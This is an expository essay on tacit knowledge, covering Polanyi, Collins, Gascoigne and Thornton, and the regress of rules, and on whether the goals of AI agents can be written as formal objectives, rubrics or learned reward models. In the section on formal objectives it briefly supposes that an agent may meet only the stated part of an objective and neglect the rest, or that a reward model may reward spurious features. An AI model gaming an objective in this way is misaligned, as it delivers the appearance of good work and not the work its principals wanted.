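# Weak and strong tacit knowledge, and whether tacitness is permanent

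## Tacit knowledge, formal objectives and three strengths of the claim

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not stated, or cannot state. Swimmers stay afloat without knowing what keeps them up, and native speakers hear that a sentence is wrong before they can name the rule it breaks. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, and it has spread to sociology, education, management and AI research. It matters in AI because people who build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf) have to give each agent a goal. If part of what people want from good work is tacit, it is unclear how much of that goal anyone can write down.

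### What Polanyi's sentence leaves open

Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a million others but usually cannot tell how they do it. He concluded that most of this knowledge cannot be put into words.

Hardly anyone disputes the example, but it leaves open what "cannot" means. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the philosopher Tim Thornton (2013) asks whether Polanyi meant that people cannot tell all they know at any one time, or that they can never tell it. It is also unclear whether each part of the knowledge can be put into words and only the whole cannot, or whether the parts themselves cannot be put into words.

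Polanyi's earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), leaves the matter open. It describes how the British police helped witnesses who could give only a vague description of a face to tell a good deal more. The police kept a slide file of 550 facial characteristics, such as sets of eyes, lips and chins. The witness picked the ones closest to the remembered face, and the police combined them into a composite picture. Polanyi thought this was still not enough, because the composite served only as one clue among others. Even a real photograph can fail. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a man called Gold, his suspected accomplice, and recognised him only on seeing a film of him walking about.

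The slide file let people communicate more of what they knew, but not all of it. The remaining limit could come from the police equipment of 1962 or from telling itself, and the article has passages that fit either reading. Polanyi grants that motion studies (detailed records of how people move) can identify some of the muscular acts that a skilled performer could carry out but not name. That looks like knowledge nobody had yet stated. But he also calls motion studies "always incomplete", because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still discover the knack of coordinating them.

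In an experiment by the psychologist Ralph Hefferline and colleagues, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect the twitch only by amplifying its electrical current a million times. Polanyi calls knowledge at this level "unspecifiable in a stronger sense", although an instrument did reveal the twitch to the experimenters, if not to the person making it. He later writes that "all understanding is tacit", which includes understanding any sentence in which someone tries to tell what they know, and no instrument could make that understanding explicit.

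Later writers did not use the phrase more consistently. Gourlay, in *‘Tacit knowledge’*, reviewed empirical research that relied on it and found eight different uses, some of which included things that people knew explicitly.

### Not yet, not in practice, not ever

The claim can be split into three. The weak claim is that the knowledge is merely *unarticulated*, meaning that nobody has stated it but somebody could if they tried. For example, the owner of an old house knows that the back door locks only if you lift the handle first. She has never mentioned it because she does it without thinking. If a guest can't lock the door, she can explain all of this knowledge in one sentence.

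The middle claim is that the knowledge is *inarticulable in practice*, meaning that nobody can state it completely or usably with the people, time and tools available. Most people recognise a close friend on the telephone from a single "hello", but few could describe the voice well enough for a stranger to pick it out of a hundred. An acoustics laboratory with recordings would get much further, though perhaps only with measurements that no listener could apply by ear, which is why the definition includes "usably". The middle claim is relative to a date and a set of tools, and anyone who makes it should specify both, because a better tool can make it false.

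The strong claim is that some knowledge is *inarticulable in principle*, meaning that no speaker could state it completely with any tools. The smell of coffee is a well-known candidate. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in *Philosophical Investigations* why people cannot describe it, and whether they merely lack the words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) opens with his question and says that some concepts may be fully inarticulable, while for others people may not yet have found the right words, or the right speakers and listeners. If the strong claim is true of coffee, then a richer vocabulary, trained tasters or a complete chemical analysis would not be enough to describe its smell completely. Because the claim covers every possible speaker and tool, including tools that nobody has built, a long record of failed descriptions cannot establish it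 without an argument that the failures must continue. A partial description does not refute it either, because the claim rules out only complete ones.

From the outside the three situations look much the same. An experienced editor who answers "I just know" when a trainee asks why one draft is better may never have tried to say, may have tried and run out of time and vocabulary, or may know something that no words could carry. The shrug alone does not tell them apart. (The sociologist Harry Collins also uses the labels weak, medium and strong, for his three kinds of tacit knowledge, but he sorts by the reason the knowledge is hard to make explicit.)

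### Articulating and codifying

The word "state" is also ambiguous, because it can mean to articulate or to codify. To *articulate* knowledge is to convey it to someone in words, if necessary with pointing, examples or demonstration in the situation. To *codify* it is stricter, because it requires expressing the knowledge in general terms that people can understand and apply without being in that situation.

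Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, compares two ways of making a béchamel sauce. One is to follow a recipe with measured ingredients, a set heat and a set time. The other is to work by eye, judging roughly equal amounts of butter and flour, frying the mixture until it looks right and adding milk a little at a time. The sauce thins with each addition and then stiffens again, more slowly as the milk builds up, and the cook has to stop before there is too much milk for it to thicken. At the stove, a cook who works by eye can explain the method by saying "that degree of stiffness" or "that much more milk" and pointing into the pan. An onlooker with some feel for cooking can learn from this. The cook has articulated the knowledge without codifying it, because the same words in a letter would convey almost nothing to a reader who can't see the pan.

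Each of the three claims therefore comes in two versions, and a person can accept one and reject the other. Gascoigne and Thornton (2013), in *Knowing how and knowing that*, for example, deny that people can codify all knowledge in "context-independent terms", but hold that people can articulate all of it if context-dependent terms also count.

### Three ways to give an agent its goal

An organisation that wants an AI agent to edit its reports well can give the agent that goal in three ways, which differ in how much anyone has to state beforehand.

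A *formal objective* is a goal written as a program or logical formula, so that a machine can check whether the agent has met it. For a report, the program might check that the text runs to fewer than 3,000 words, that every figure in the prose matches the table it comes from, and that no cross-reference points to a missing section. Formal objectives can also specify the order of events. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) specifies tasks with reward machines, which are simple automata that track the subgoals an agent has reached and issue rewards accordingly. In one example, the agent receives a reward of 1 after reaching a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. An editing version might require the agent to correct the figures, then cut the text to length, then bring the summary into line with the new text. At every step, the automaton takes as input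 whether each proposition on a list is true, such as "the agent is at a green object". "The summary matches the text" would have to be one of these propositions, and for the whole objective to be formal, the procedure for deciding whether it is true would have to be a program too.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria in ordinary language that a person or a language model applies to the agent's work. The organisation might write that the first paragraph should give the main finding, that no cut should break the argument, and that the tone should suit readers from outside the department. The organisation does not have to define tone in code, but it does have to think of the criterion and word it so that the judge interprets it as intended.

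With a *learned reward model*, nobody states the criteria. The organisation collects pairs of edited reports, records which of each pair its senior editors preferred, and trains a model to give the preferred version the higher score. The model then scores the agent's new edits. The scores can reflect anything the editors responded to, including things they could not have named, as long as it shows in the text and there are enough examples. The scores can also reflect coincidences in the examples. If the preferred versions happened to be shorter, the model may reward brevity even though none of the editors cared about it.

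Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, compare three ways of predicting which work people will favour: programs, rubrics and models trained on human judgements. They match each to a current method of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Programs correspond to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the rewards come from automatic checks. Rubrics correspond to reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where they come from an AI judge, and models trained on human judgements correspond to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they come from a model of human preferences.

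In their software example, a program can check that a proposed change makes failing tests pass and doesn't cause any passing test to fail, while a rubric can include the criteria that the change serves a single purpose and is easy to review. For an academic paper, they count reproducible experiments as something a program can check and comparison with appropriate baselines as something people can describe in words. Their example of a quality that fits neither category is "elegant presentation". People can write that phrase in a rubric, but a judge who reads it may not pick out the same papers as people in the field do.

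### The argument against formal objectives

People combine these ideas into an argument that takes various forms. The most valuable professional work depends on tacit knowledge, because good editors, doctors and engineers know more about their work than they can tell. A formal objective can contain only what someone has managed to state, so any formal objective for such work will leave out part of what makes the work good. An agent that pursues the objective will deliver the stated part and may neglect the rest. So nobody can formally specify the goal of an agent that does valued work.

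People who argue this way seldom say which of the three claims they rely on. The wording of *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for agents that learn from professionals, is typical. It cites Polanyi for the claim that much of what experts know "cannot be fully articulated", but does not say whether "cannot" means with present methods or with any method, or whether an expert who explains by pointing at a case has articulated something.

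Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, is a rare exception. Cheng distinguishes knowledge that is "too much to write down" from knowledge that is "impossible to write down", and opts for the second. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones at that point, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just applied, and so on back to the wrist. Cheng holds that no list of if-then rules, however long, can capture variables that depend on one another continuously in this way. But the wording is inconsistent. A page or so earlier, Cheng makes only the middle claim, allowing that "in theory, human language can describe any phenomenon" and that a thick enough manual would do, and calling this impossible only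 "in practice".

The argument also fails to distinguish how someone does the work from what counts as good work, either of which may be tacit. Cyclists cannot say how they keep their balance, but a program with access to a sensor can easily check whether a bicycle has stayed upright for a hundred metres. Cook Ding's knowledge, as Cheng describes it, is likewise knowledge of how to cut. It would probably be much easier to write a test for whether the joints have separated cleanly than for that knowledge.

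In the editing case, a senior editor may have no idea how she spotted the sentence that belonged at the top of the report. Someone can still write an objective, since the agent can find such sentences in its own way. But if she cannot say what makes the edited report better than the draft, she cannot state the objective itself. Real expertise often combines skill in doing a task with skill in judging the result. Polanyi gives the example of a doctor who needs delicate skill both to tap a patient's chest and to recognise what the sound and feel mean. The tacit knowledge that matters for formal objectives is the knowledge people use to judge the result.

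## Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Whether the senior editor could ever say what makes the edited report better depends partly on what stops her now. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds by such obstacles. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how people deal with one another; the editor might be keeping what she knows to herself. Somatic tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the human body and brain; she might be reacting to something in the prose too quickly to describe it. Collective tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of what a society is; she might be applying a standard that she absorbed over years among other editors. Collins labels these kinds weak, medium and strong, in order of how hard each is to make explicit.

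Collins finds it strange that anyone can tell anything, and he thinks earlier writers looked for the puzzle in the wrong place. Cats hunt and trees grow leaves without telling anyone how, and for most of history people have also done most things without explaining how. He therefore spends his first three chapters on the word "explicit" before turning to the tacit.

### Strings and four senses of "explicable"

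Collins begins with *strings*, which he defines as "bits of stuff inscribed with patterns". Examples include a printed page, a spoken sentence (a pattern in the air), a photograph and the marks that waves leave on a beach. Strings are physical things with no meaning in themselves, and their effect depends on what they interact with.

A string can affect something in four ways. It can strike the thing physically, as when people used to treat a swollen tendon by hitting it with the family Bible. It can leave a copy of its pattern, as a printing plate does on paper, or as a times table does in a child who learns to chant it without understanding. It can trigger a mechanical response, or a person can interpret it. Collins illustrates the difference between response and interpretation with a sergeant major's shout of "'Shun!" Fully trained soldiers respond mechanically, coming to attention before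 they have thought about it. New recruits interpret the shout. They work out that it means "come to attention" and then obey, and they could probably relax instead if the sergeant told them that was what it meant today.

Interpretation requires a language, and Collins holds that languages exist in societies. A computer can turn the works of Shakespeare into binary code and back without losing anything, because it only converts one string into another. But anyone who restates a speech in different words risks losing some of its meaning, and no procedure can eliminate that risk.

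A string often fails to get knowledge across. Sometimes a longer one will work. In an old joke that Collins retells, the regulars in a pub shout numbers at one another and laugh, because each number stands for a story they all know. A stranger gets nothing from the number, but the regulars could tell him the story. In other cases the receiver has to change. Instructions for lifting a 250-pound weight are no use to most readers until they have spent months building the muscles. Collins doesn't count changes in the receiver as making knowledge explicit, which leaves him with four senses of "explicable":

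- *Elaboration*: a longer string conveys what a shorter one did not, as when the regulars tell the whole story.
- *Transformation*: a physical change to the string lets people read it, as when someone magnifies a microdot.
- *Mechanization*: a machine reproduces what a person does.
- *Explanation*: scientists describe the causes and effects at work.

Knowledge can be explicable in one of these senses and not in another. Collins describes a robot that paints chairs. A skilled worker guides its spray head over one chair while the robot records the movements on magnetic tape. The robot can then paint identical chairs although nobody has described the movements in words, which is mechanization without elaboration. Collins also quotes a newspaper piece that explains a rugby kick in terms of a rectangular hyperbola and an ellipsoid of revolution. That explanation might help someone pass a ballistics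 exam, but it wouldn't help anyone kick the ball.

The claim that some knowledge "can be made explicit" is therefore incomplete unless we specify in which sense and for whom. The senses also correspond roughly to the ways of giving an agent its goal. A rubric needs elaboration, because a judge has to understand the words. A formal objective needs someone to mechanize the judgement of whether the work is good. But a learned reward model that scored reports just as the senior editors would have would also count as mechanization, even if nobody could name a single criterion. Mechanization, Collins's third sense, therefore includes things that most people wouldn't call putting knowledge into words.

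### Relational knowledge: what people could tell but don't

Collins gives five reasons why relational knowledge goes unsaid. The first is secrecy. He cites a study of Japanese potters who expected apprentices to "steal" the master's secrets by watching, and who answered questions by asking why the apprentice had not been looking. Another reason is that some things are much easier to point at than to describe. A third is cost. An old warehouseman can walk straight to any part that a colleague describes, but he could not list where everything is. The firm could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but that may not be worth the money.

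The remaining two reasons involve no choice. A speaker may leave out something essential because she wrongly assumes the listener already knows it, which Collins calls *mismatched saliences*. Or nobody may have realised that a detail matters, as with early laser builders who kept one wire short only because they were copying a design that worked.

People can state any single piece of relational tacit knowledge once the obstacle to stating it is gone. The potter can answer the question, the listener can reveal his ignorance, and an experiment can show that the length of the wire matters. But Collins argues that people cannot state all of it at once. He expects secrecy to last about as long as crime does. To prevent every mismatch, everyone would have to know what is in everyone else's head, and to recognise every unrecognised detail, scientists would have to complete science.

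Each item of relational knowledge is therefore unarticulated in the weak sense, but in practice nobody could articulate all of it. For example, people who write down criteria for good work can add any criterion that somebody thinks to mention, but they can't know whether the list is complete.

### Somatic knowledge: the bicycle formula

Collins takes his main example of somatic knowledge, balancing on a bicycle, from Polanyi. He points out that Polanyi stated the rule for balancing three pages after calling the skill tacit. The rule is that when a bicycle moving at speed v leans at an angle α, the rider must steer into a curve on the same side with a radius proportional to v²/α.

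Polanyi gives only a proportion, but elementary mechanics supplies the full formula for a steady turn:

r = v²/(g tan α)

Here r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Gravity tips a leaning bicycle further over, with an effect proportional to g sin α. Turning towards the lean pushes the bicycle back upright, with an effect proportional to (v²/r) cos α. Setting the two effects equal gives the formula, which becomes Polanyi's version for small angles, where tan α is almost equal to α. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 0.1 radian (a little under 6 degrees), the radius is 25/(9.81 × 0.1003), or about 25 metres. A tighter curve brings the bicycle up again, and a wider one lets it keep falling. At twice the speed and the same lean, the radius is about 100 metres.

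No rider could work this out fast enough to balance. If the centre of mass of the bicycle and rider is about a metre above the ground and nobody steers, a lean of 0.1 radian doubles in roughly 0.4 seconds. A robot with good sensors and a fast processor could measure the speed and the angle, calculate the radius and turn the handlebars well within that time.

Collins asks the reader to imagine cycling on a small asteroid. If its gravity were a ten-thousandth of the Earth's, the bicycle's lean would take about 42 seconds to double, and the rider would have to crawl along at 5 centimetres per second to make the same 25-metre turn. She would then have time to look up the right steering angle in a booklet, much as people follow instructions to assemble flat-pack furniture. Collins calls this *somatic-limit* knowledge. Scientists can explain it and machines can use it, but human bodies are too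 slow to follow the instructions. He thinks winning at chess is similar, since grandmasters who had a hundred years for each move could calculate as far ahead as a computer does.

*Somatic-affordance* knowledge, by contrast, depends on the material people are made of, so a machine made of something else may not be able to do the same things. Collins gives the example of a sieve. Anyone can sort irregular stones into two heaps by shaking them through one. To get the same heaps by calculation, one would need to know the stones' shapes and friction, the number of holes, and how hard and how long someone shook the sieve. The sieve is not mysterious, but copying its results by other means could be hopelessly laborious. Tendons and neurons may be like this too. Collins sees no reason in principle why scientists could not describe what they do, although he accepts that engineers may never reproduce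 all of it.

Somatic knowledge supports at most the middle claim, then, and for balancing a bicycle even that holds only for human riders. (Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that a formula for a robot tells us about the task and not about what the rider knows.)

### Collective knowledge: riding in traffic

Besides balancing, a cyclist at a busy junction has to judge whether a driver who has slowed down is giving way or looking for a side street, and how far she can move into the lane before other people think she is pushing in. The answers are different in Amsterdam and Delhi, so someone who has learned them in one city has to learn again in the other. Low gravity would not help much with these judgments, because although the cyclist would have time to consult the booklet, it is unclear what anyone could write in it.

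Rules do not contain the rules for applying them, a point Collins takes from Wittgenstein. His example is the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street". What counts as too close depends on whether the pavement is crowded or empty, among other things, so anyone following the rule needs a further rule for each kind of situation, and another for recognising which situation they are in. Nobody can list all these rules, yet most people walk down the street without giving offence.

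Collins describes the same contrast in terms of two kinds of action. A *mimeomorphic* action is one that someone can reproduce by copying the visible behaviour, without understanding it. A salute is mimeomorphic, because a good one looks nearly the same every time, and a machine might do it better than a soldier. Balancing on a bicycle is also mimeomorphic. A *polimorphic* action takes different forms in different social situations, and the same behaviour can also amount to different actions. Greeting people is polimorphic, because a colleague greeted in exactly the same way every time would soon take it as a joke, an insult or a sign of madness. Riding in traffic is polimorphic too, because edging forward can be polite, assertive or rude, depending on who else is there and what they expect.

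One task can involve both kinds of action. Collins is 69 inches tall, which a pocket calculator converts to 175.26 centimetres. He calls the figure ridiculous, because his height changes by more than a quarter of a centimetre depending on how he brushes his hair. The calculator multiplies, and a person who knows what people use heights for rounds the result.

According to Collins, the only known way to acquire collective knowledge is *socialisation*, which means spending time among the people who have it and joining in their talk and practices. He argues that instructions can't replace this because languages and customs keep changing, so the learner needs an ability that changes with them. Someone who learned only a fixed set of responses would sound wooden at first and soon outdated.

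This is a good argument against a rulebook that nobody revises, but it is weaker against a very detailed description of one society in one year, or one that somebody keeps up to date. The regress of rules is a more serious problem because it applies on any given day. It shows that written rules depend on a reader who already knows how to apply them, but not that the reader has to be human or that nobody could ever explain how the reader does it.

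Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, questions whether this knowledge is collective. He argues that Collins's evidence concerns only social facts, about how people interact, and does not support his conclusions about a collective. If that is right, each cyclist may simply have her own habits, adjusted through dealing with other road users. There would be no single body of traffic knowledge to describe, although each cyclist's knowledge might be just as hard to write down.

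### Impossible, or nobody knows how?

Collins doesn't say that collective knowledge must stay tacit for ever, although the label "strong" suggests it. Before he discusses the three kinds, he distinguishes eight senses of "cannot", from logical impossibility down to "I cannot tell you because it's a secret". Three are relevant here. Some things, such as travelling faster than light, are impossible because of a scientific principle. Others are *technologically* impossible, meaning that they would require a new principle that nobody can yet foresee. Before the telephone and radio, people would have put talking to someone many miles away in this category. Finally, people lack the *technical competence* to do some things that require no new principle, as scholars did before they managed to translate the Rosetta Stone.

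Collins says that he will not prove anything in the book impossible as a matter of scientific principle. When he writes that he cannot foresee how some tacit knowledge could become explicit, he is "agnostic" about why. Scientists may one day find a principle that forbids it, as they did with perpetual motion machines, or someone may make the knowledge explicit by "so far unimagined means". He thinks the obstacle is technological impossibility in his sense, because someone would first have to solve what he calls the socialisation problem. He expects some readers to believe that only technical competence is missing, but he thinks he is right.

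Collins is more direct in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers. He says that relational and somatic knowledge are explicable in principle, but that collective knowledge is not explicable "as far as we can foresee". He means that small steps from what people know now will not make it explicable. "There is no prophecy in the book", he adds, and some genius may find a scientific explanation of the social tomorrow. Collective knowledge may then become explicable too.

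Collins's "strong" kind is therefore an instance of the middle claim. He made the claim in 2010 and predicted that gradual progress would not be enough, but he did not argue that such knowledge is permanently tacit. Some of his readers have made his position sound more final. The physician Stephen Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, credits Collins with a convincing argument that collective knowledge can "never be made wholly explicit", even with huge supercomputers or armies of researchers. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, summarises Collins's position as the claim that such knowledge "cannot be reduced".

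In *Ineffable, Tacit, Explicable and Explicit*, a review of the book, the philosopher Charles Lowney quotes Collins as calling his division "a falsifiable claim". Collins holds that polimorphic actions are not explicable in any of his four senses, one of which is mechanization. A machine that coped with greetings and traffic as well as people do would therefore count against his position, even if nobody could extract a rule from it.

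### The exchange with Henry and Lowney

Henry finds the three kinds useful in medicine. The relational kind includes a patient's annoyance, which a doctor who is running late may fail to notice. The somatic kind includes the level of antibodies in the patient's blood, which she cannot feel but a machine could measure. Henry counts the ability to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn as collective, and a flow chart for diagnosing rashes is useful only to someone who already has that ability.

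His main objection is that Collins neglects the process of knowing. In Henry's view, whether knowledge is tacit depends on how it functions for the person relying on it, and a doctor examining a rash experiences all three kinds in the same way. Collins agrees that they feel alike, and suggests that this is why nobody had separated them before. On the larger point he replies that he is a sociologist, interested in what groups know and how it spreads. But he admits to a loose end. He treats knowledge as a kind of "stuff" that people pass around, while also holding that only humans know anything, and he doesn't think he has found the right way to put the two together. Henry himself accepts that Collins's approach is the one to use for questions about AI, and that it helps less with understanding how doctors and patients reach decisions. (Henry also wanted to know how strings relate to strings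 in computer science. Collins answers that he was looking for a word that meant almost nothing, and that "grom" might have been a better choice.)

Lowney's review is more critical. He complains that Collins groups master craftsmen with sieves and copy typists, which ignores the craftsmen's judgement and creativity. A fighter, for example, may respond well to a blow he has never met before. Lowney also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate what the body contributes from what the culture contributes when a jazz musician finds the right next chord.

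Collins replies that he never assigned a whole craft to one kind, because all three usually occur together. In his analysis of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but they can't make the collective judgement of how much the finished product may vary and still be acceptable. Likewise, a martial artist could win by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but a shared standard makes this the wrong move.

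This part of the exchange matters most for formal objectives, because Collins's reply puts at least some of the knowledge that people use to judge results in the collective category, which he does not know how to make explicit. If he is right, "a well-edited report" is hard to specify mainly because the standard is shared among editors, and less because any one editor's reactions are fast or subtle. The reply does not fully answer Lowney, who thinks that craftsmen make judgements at every stage of the work and learn to make them by doing it. The standard for the finished product may therefore be less separate from the making than the baker example suggests.

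Lowney also objects that Collins draws too sharp a line between what can become explicit and what cannot. He wants room for knowledge that people can state indirectly, or state more and more of without ever finishing. Without that middle ground, he fears, the tacit will shrink to something nobody can say anything about, and readers will dismiss it as nonsense. Collins answers that collective knowledge has visible consequences, so it is not nonsense. He compares it to Newton's gravity, which nobody could see or touch but which had effects.

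That answers the charge of nonsense, but Lowney seems to be right about the middle ground. In one of Henry's own interviews, for example, a patient explained that she liked her doctor because her previous one had been much less kind. Henry classes this as a collective judgement because it depends on what counts as kindness in a doctor. The patient could state it, and another patient would understand her, even though Henry thinks nobody could turn it into a universal rule for predicting which doctors will satisfy their patients.

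## Gascoigne and Thornton on knowledge that can be shown but not codified

Lowney wanted room for knowledge that people can state indirectly, or bit by bit, without ever finishing. In *Tacit Knowledge* (2013), the philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton take a similar view. They hold that people can put everything they know into words, as long as they may also point and demonstrate. The book's *Introduction* starts with league tables, performance indicators and university contracts that oblige students to attend lectures. Such reforms try to replace an unspoken understanding of a practice with a codified one. Gascoigne and Thornton want to defend the judgement of doctors and other practitioners against this trend without making that judgement mysterious.

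### Tacit, or knowledge, but not obviously both

Any account of tacit knowledge has to show that what it describes is both tacit and knowledge. In the book's *Conclusion*, Gascoigne and Thornton (2013) present this as a dilemma. If nobody can say anything about what a person knows, it is unclear what the content of the knowledge is, and so whether it is knowledge at all. But if someone can state the content, it is unclear why the knowledge counts as tacit.

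Collins's early laser builders illustrate the first half. They kept one wire short because they were copying a design that worked. Thornton points out in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that they were not responding to the wire's length. The length was a by-product of copying, so nobody seems to have known anything about it, tacitly or otherwise. Thornton (2012), in *Some thoughts on Fodor's LOT for HEA SD2*, raises a similar doubt about knowing what an experience is like. If someone who has smelled coffee can't express anything about the smell, it is hard to say what she knows, as opposed to what she has experienced.

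The second half of the dilemma applies only to knowledge that supposedly cannot be put into words. A woman who has never mentioned that her back door locks only if you lift the handle has knowledge with a clear content. It is tacit in the weak sense until a guest needs it and she tells them.

### Three principles

Gascoigne and Thornton set out three principles in *Knowing how and knowing that*:

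- *Codifiability*: "All knowledge can be fully articulated, or codified, in context-independent terms."
- *Inarticulacy*: "There can be knowledge that cannot be articulated."
- *Articulacy*: "All knowledge can be articulated", and people can do this "either in context-independent terms or in context-dependent terms".

Either inarticulacy or articulacy is true, but not both. Gascoigne and Thornton accept articulacy and reject codifiability, which is consistent because codifiability implies articulacy but not the reverse. They reject inarticulacy because of the first half of the dilemma, and codifiability because of an argument about rules. On their view, the strong claim is false if "state" means articulate and true if it means codify.

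Gascoigne and Thornton define tacit knowledge as "context-dependent, conceptually structured, practical knowledge". It is practical because it is knowledge of how to do something, and context-dependent because words can express it only on the spot. Thornton's examples include Polynesian navigators, who crossed two or three hundred miles of open sea in small canoes but could not explain on land how they did it, and chick sexers, who tell male from female chicks a day after hatching. He reports that a newly qualified sexer might sort 200 chicks in 25 minutes with 95% accuracy. Thornton thinks some writers exaggerate when they suggest that the sexers had no idea how they did it. The sexers had to judge at once because handling a chick changed the visual cue, and many learned with diagrams that they later stopped needing. He writes elsewhere that such knowledge is "only effable given a chicken,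 or a Polynesian canoe, or whatever".

Gascoigne and Thornton take the idea of "conceptually structured" knowledge from the philosopher John McDowell, who discusses seeing a shade of colour that one has no name for. The viewer seems to know something that her concepts don't cover. McDowell replies that she can say "that shade", which is exactly as precise as her experience because the shade in front of her fixes what the phrase means. To count as having the concept, she must also be able to recognise the shade again, at least for a short time. She couldn't order "that shade" from a paint shop by telephone, but if the shop had a name for it, she would learn nothing more about the colour from the name. By the same reasoning, someone holding a cup of coffee can say "it smells like that", and a companion who sniffs it will understand.

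Demonstrations of skill work in a similar way. Gascoigne and Thornton discuss an example from the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson. Susan points to John on his bicycle and tells Hannah, who cannot ride, "That is a way for you to ride a bicycle." Hannah now knows that John's way of riding is a way for her to ride. Stanley and Williamson conclude that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is true. Gascoigne and Thornton think Hannah has gained only theoretical knowledge of a practical matter, because someone who knows how to do something, such as add, can normally do it, and Hannah still cannot ride. They therefore require a skilled person to do the thing while saying "like this", and a pupil who is ready to see the point of what she is shown.

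### The regress of rules

The argument against codifiability is mainly Wittgenstein's regress of rules, which Collins also relies on in his example of walking too close to others. For example, a teacher might write 2, 4, 6, 8 and ask a pupil to go on in the same way. Most people would write 10, 12, 14, 16, but the examples alone don't require it. Collins notes that in a crowd of cheering schoolchildren, the right continuation is "who do we appreciate?" The formula 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, because the second part is zero each time, but then gives 34 and 132.

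The teacher can try to remove the doubt by stating a rule, "add 2 each time". Collins points out that someone could follow this by writing another 2 on the end, to get 82, 822 and 8222. Wittgenstein's pupil makes a less obvious mistake, continuing correctly up to 1000 and then writing 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil says he went on in the same way. He naturally understands "add 2" to mean taking steps of 2 until he reaches 1000, steps of 4 through the next thousand, and steps that grow by another 2 with each thousand after that.

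So the teacher adds a second rule to explain that "add 2" means increasing the number by the same amount at every step, however large it gets. But this helps only if the pupil understands "the same amount" as the teacher does, and he already believes that he is doing the same thing each time. A third rule could explain "the same amount", but the pupil would have to interpret that one too. Each rule excludes the misunderstanding the teacher has just noticed but can itself be misunderstood. If understanding a rule always required interpreting it first, and every interpretation were another rule, nobody could understand any rule.

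Even an interpretation in the pupil's head would need to be interpreted. Wittgenstein compares a rule to a signpost, which a traveller could in theory follow in the direction from the finger back to the post. If the traveller has a mental picture that shows her how to read signposts, she still has to know how to read the picture, which is no easier than reading the signpost. Gilbert Ryle made a similar point about action in 1945. If acting intelligently always meant consulting an instruction and then applying it, each instruction would require another, because applying an instruction also takes intelligence.

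People do continue number series and follow signposts, so at some point they know how to go on without consulting any further statement. Gascoigne and Thornton think nobody can fully codify this knowledge. Their argument rules out a text so complete that a reader could apply it without any know-how of her own. It doesn't identify any particular piece of knowledge that resists codification, since each time the teacher finds out what the pupil has misunderstood, she can write a rule to exclude that misunderstanding.

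### Does an explanation leave something out?

Collins and Thornton draw different conclusions from the regress. In *Changing Order* (1985), long before he distinguished his three kinds, Collins argued that everyone knows how to continue the series although nobody can fully specify the rule, so "there must be something more to a rule than its specifiability". He called the missing part tacit knowledge and held that people acquire it by belonging to a society. On this view every explanation is incomplete, and the learner can complete it only with something that nobody has told her.

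Thornton argues that Collins has adopted the view of Wittgenstein's opponent. In *Philosophical Investigations* an imaginary objector complains that a teacher gives only examples and leaves the pupil to guess the essential thing. Wittgenstein answers, "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." The teacher has no fuller version of the rule in mind that the examples only hint at. The pupil could have misunderstood, but that doesn't mean he had to choose between interpretations, any more than drivers do at a stop sign. McDowell concludes that the regress depends on a mistaken first step, the assumption that there is always a gap between a statement of a rule and what counts as following it.

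Thornton also has three objections to treating tacit knowledge as a gap-filler. First, it presupposes that the real rule exists beyond anything people say or do, like rails stretching to infinity, a picture Wittgenstein was trying to get rid of. Second, it makes it hard to see how the pupil could know the rule. Infinitely many rules fit what the teacher said, and nothing would justify the pupil in choosing the right one, even if his upbringing inclined him to it. Third, nobody could say what the gap-filler contained, because a teacher who could say it would include it in the explanation. That leads back to the first half of the dilemma.

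Collins and Thornton disagree less than they seem to. Both appeal to training in a shared practice, and both would expect an explanation to fail with someone who lacked that training. Thornton says that a rule is explicit only for those with "the right eyes to see or ears to hear". They differ over what happens when an explanation succeeds. Collins thinks the teacher left something out that the pupil already had, while Thornton thinks the teacher said everything and the pupil was able to take it in. It's hard to think of anything an observer in the classroom could see that would settle this. But if Thornton is right, the regress supports only the claim about codification, and not the idea that people know something nobody could ever tell.

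### The typist and the machine

Thornton also criticises Collins's later book for describing tasks and processes when it is supposed to describe knowledge. His objection to the bicycle formula is one instance of this criticism. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, his example is typing. A skilled typist finds the keys without thinking about where they are, a beginner has to look for each one, and a typing robot finds them presumably without knowing anything. Thornton suggests that the skilled typist has tacit knowledge, the beginner explicit knowledge and the robot none, and that an analysis of tacit knowledge should distinguish between them.

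Collins is less interested in these differences. He observes that people type more slowly when they pay attention to the keys, but says that such limits have "nothing to do with knowledge as knowledge", since a machine could follow the rules at full speed. Because Collins counts mechanization as one way of making knowledge explicit, a typist's knowledge becomes less tacit when an engineer builds a typing machine, even though nothing about the typist has changed. Thornton calls this "action at a distance". Likewise, the knowledge of a cook who makes a white sauce by eye would become explicit as soon as a food scientist explained what happens in the pan.

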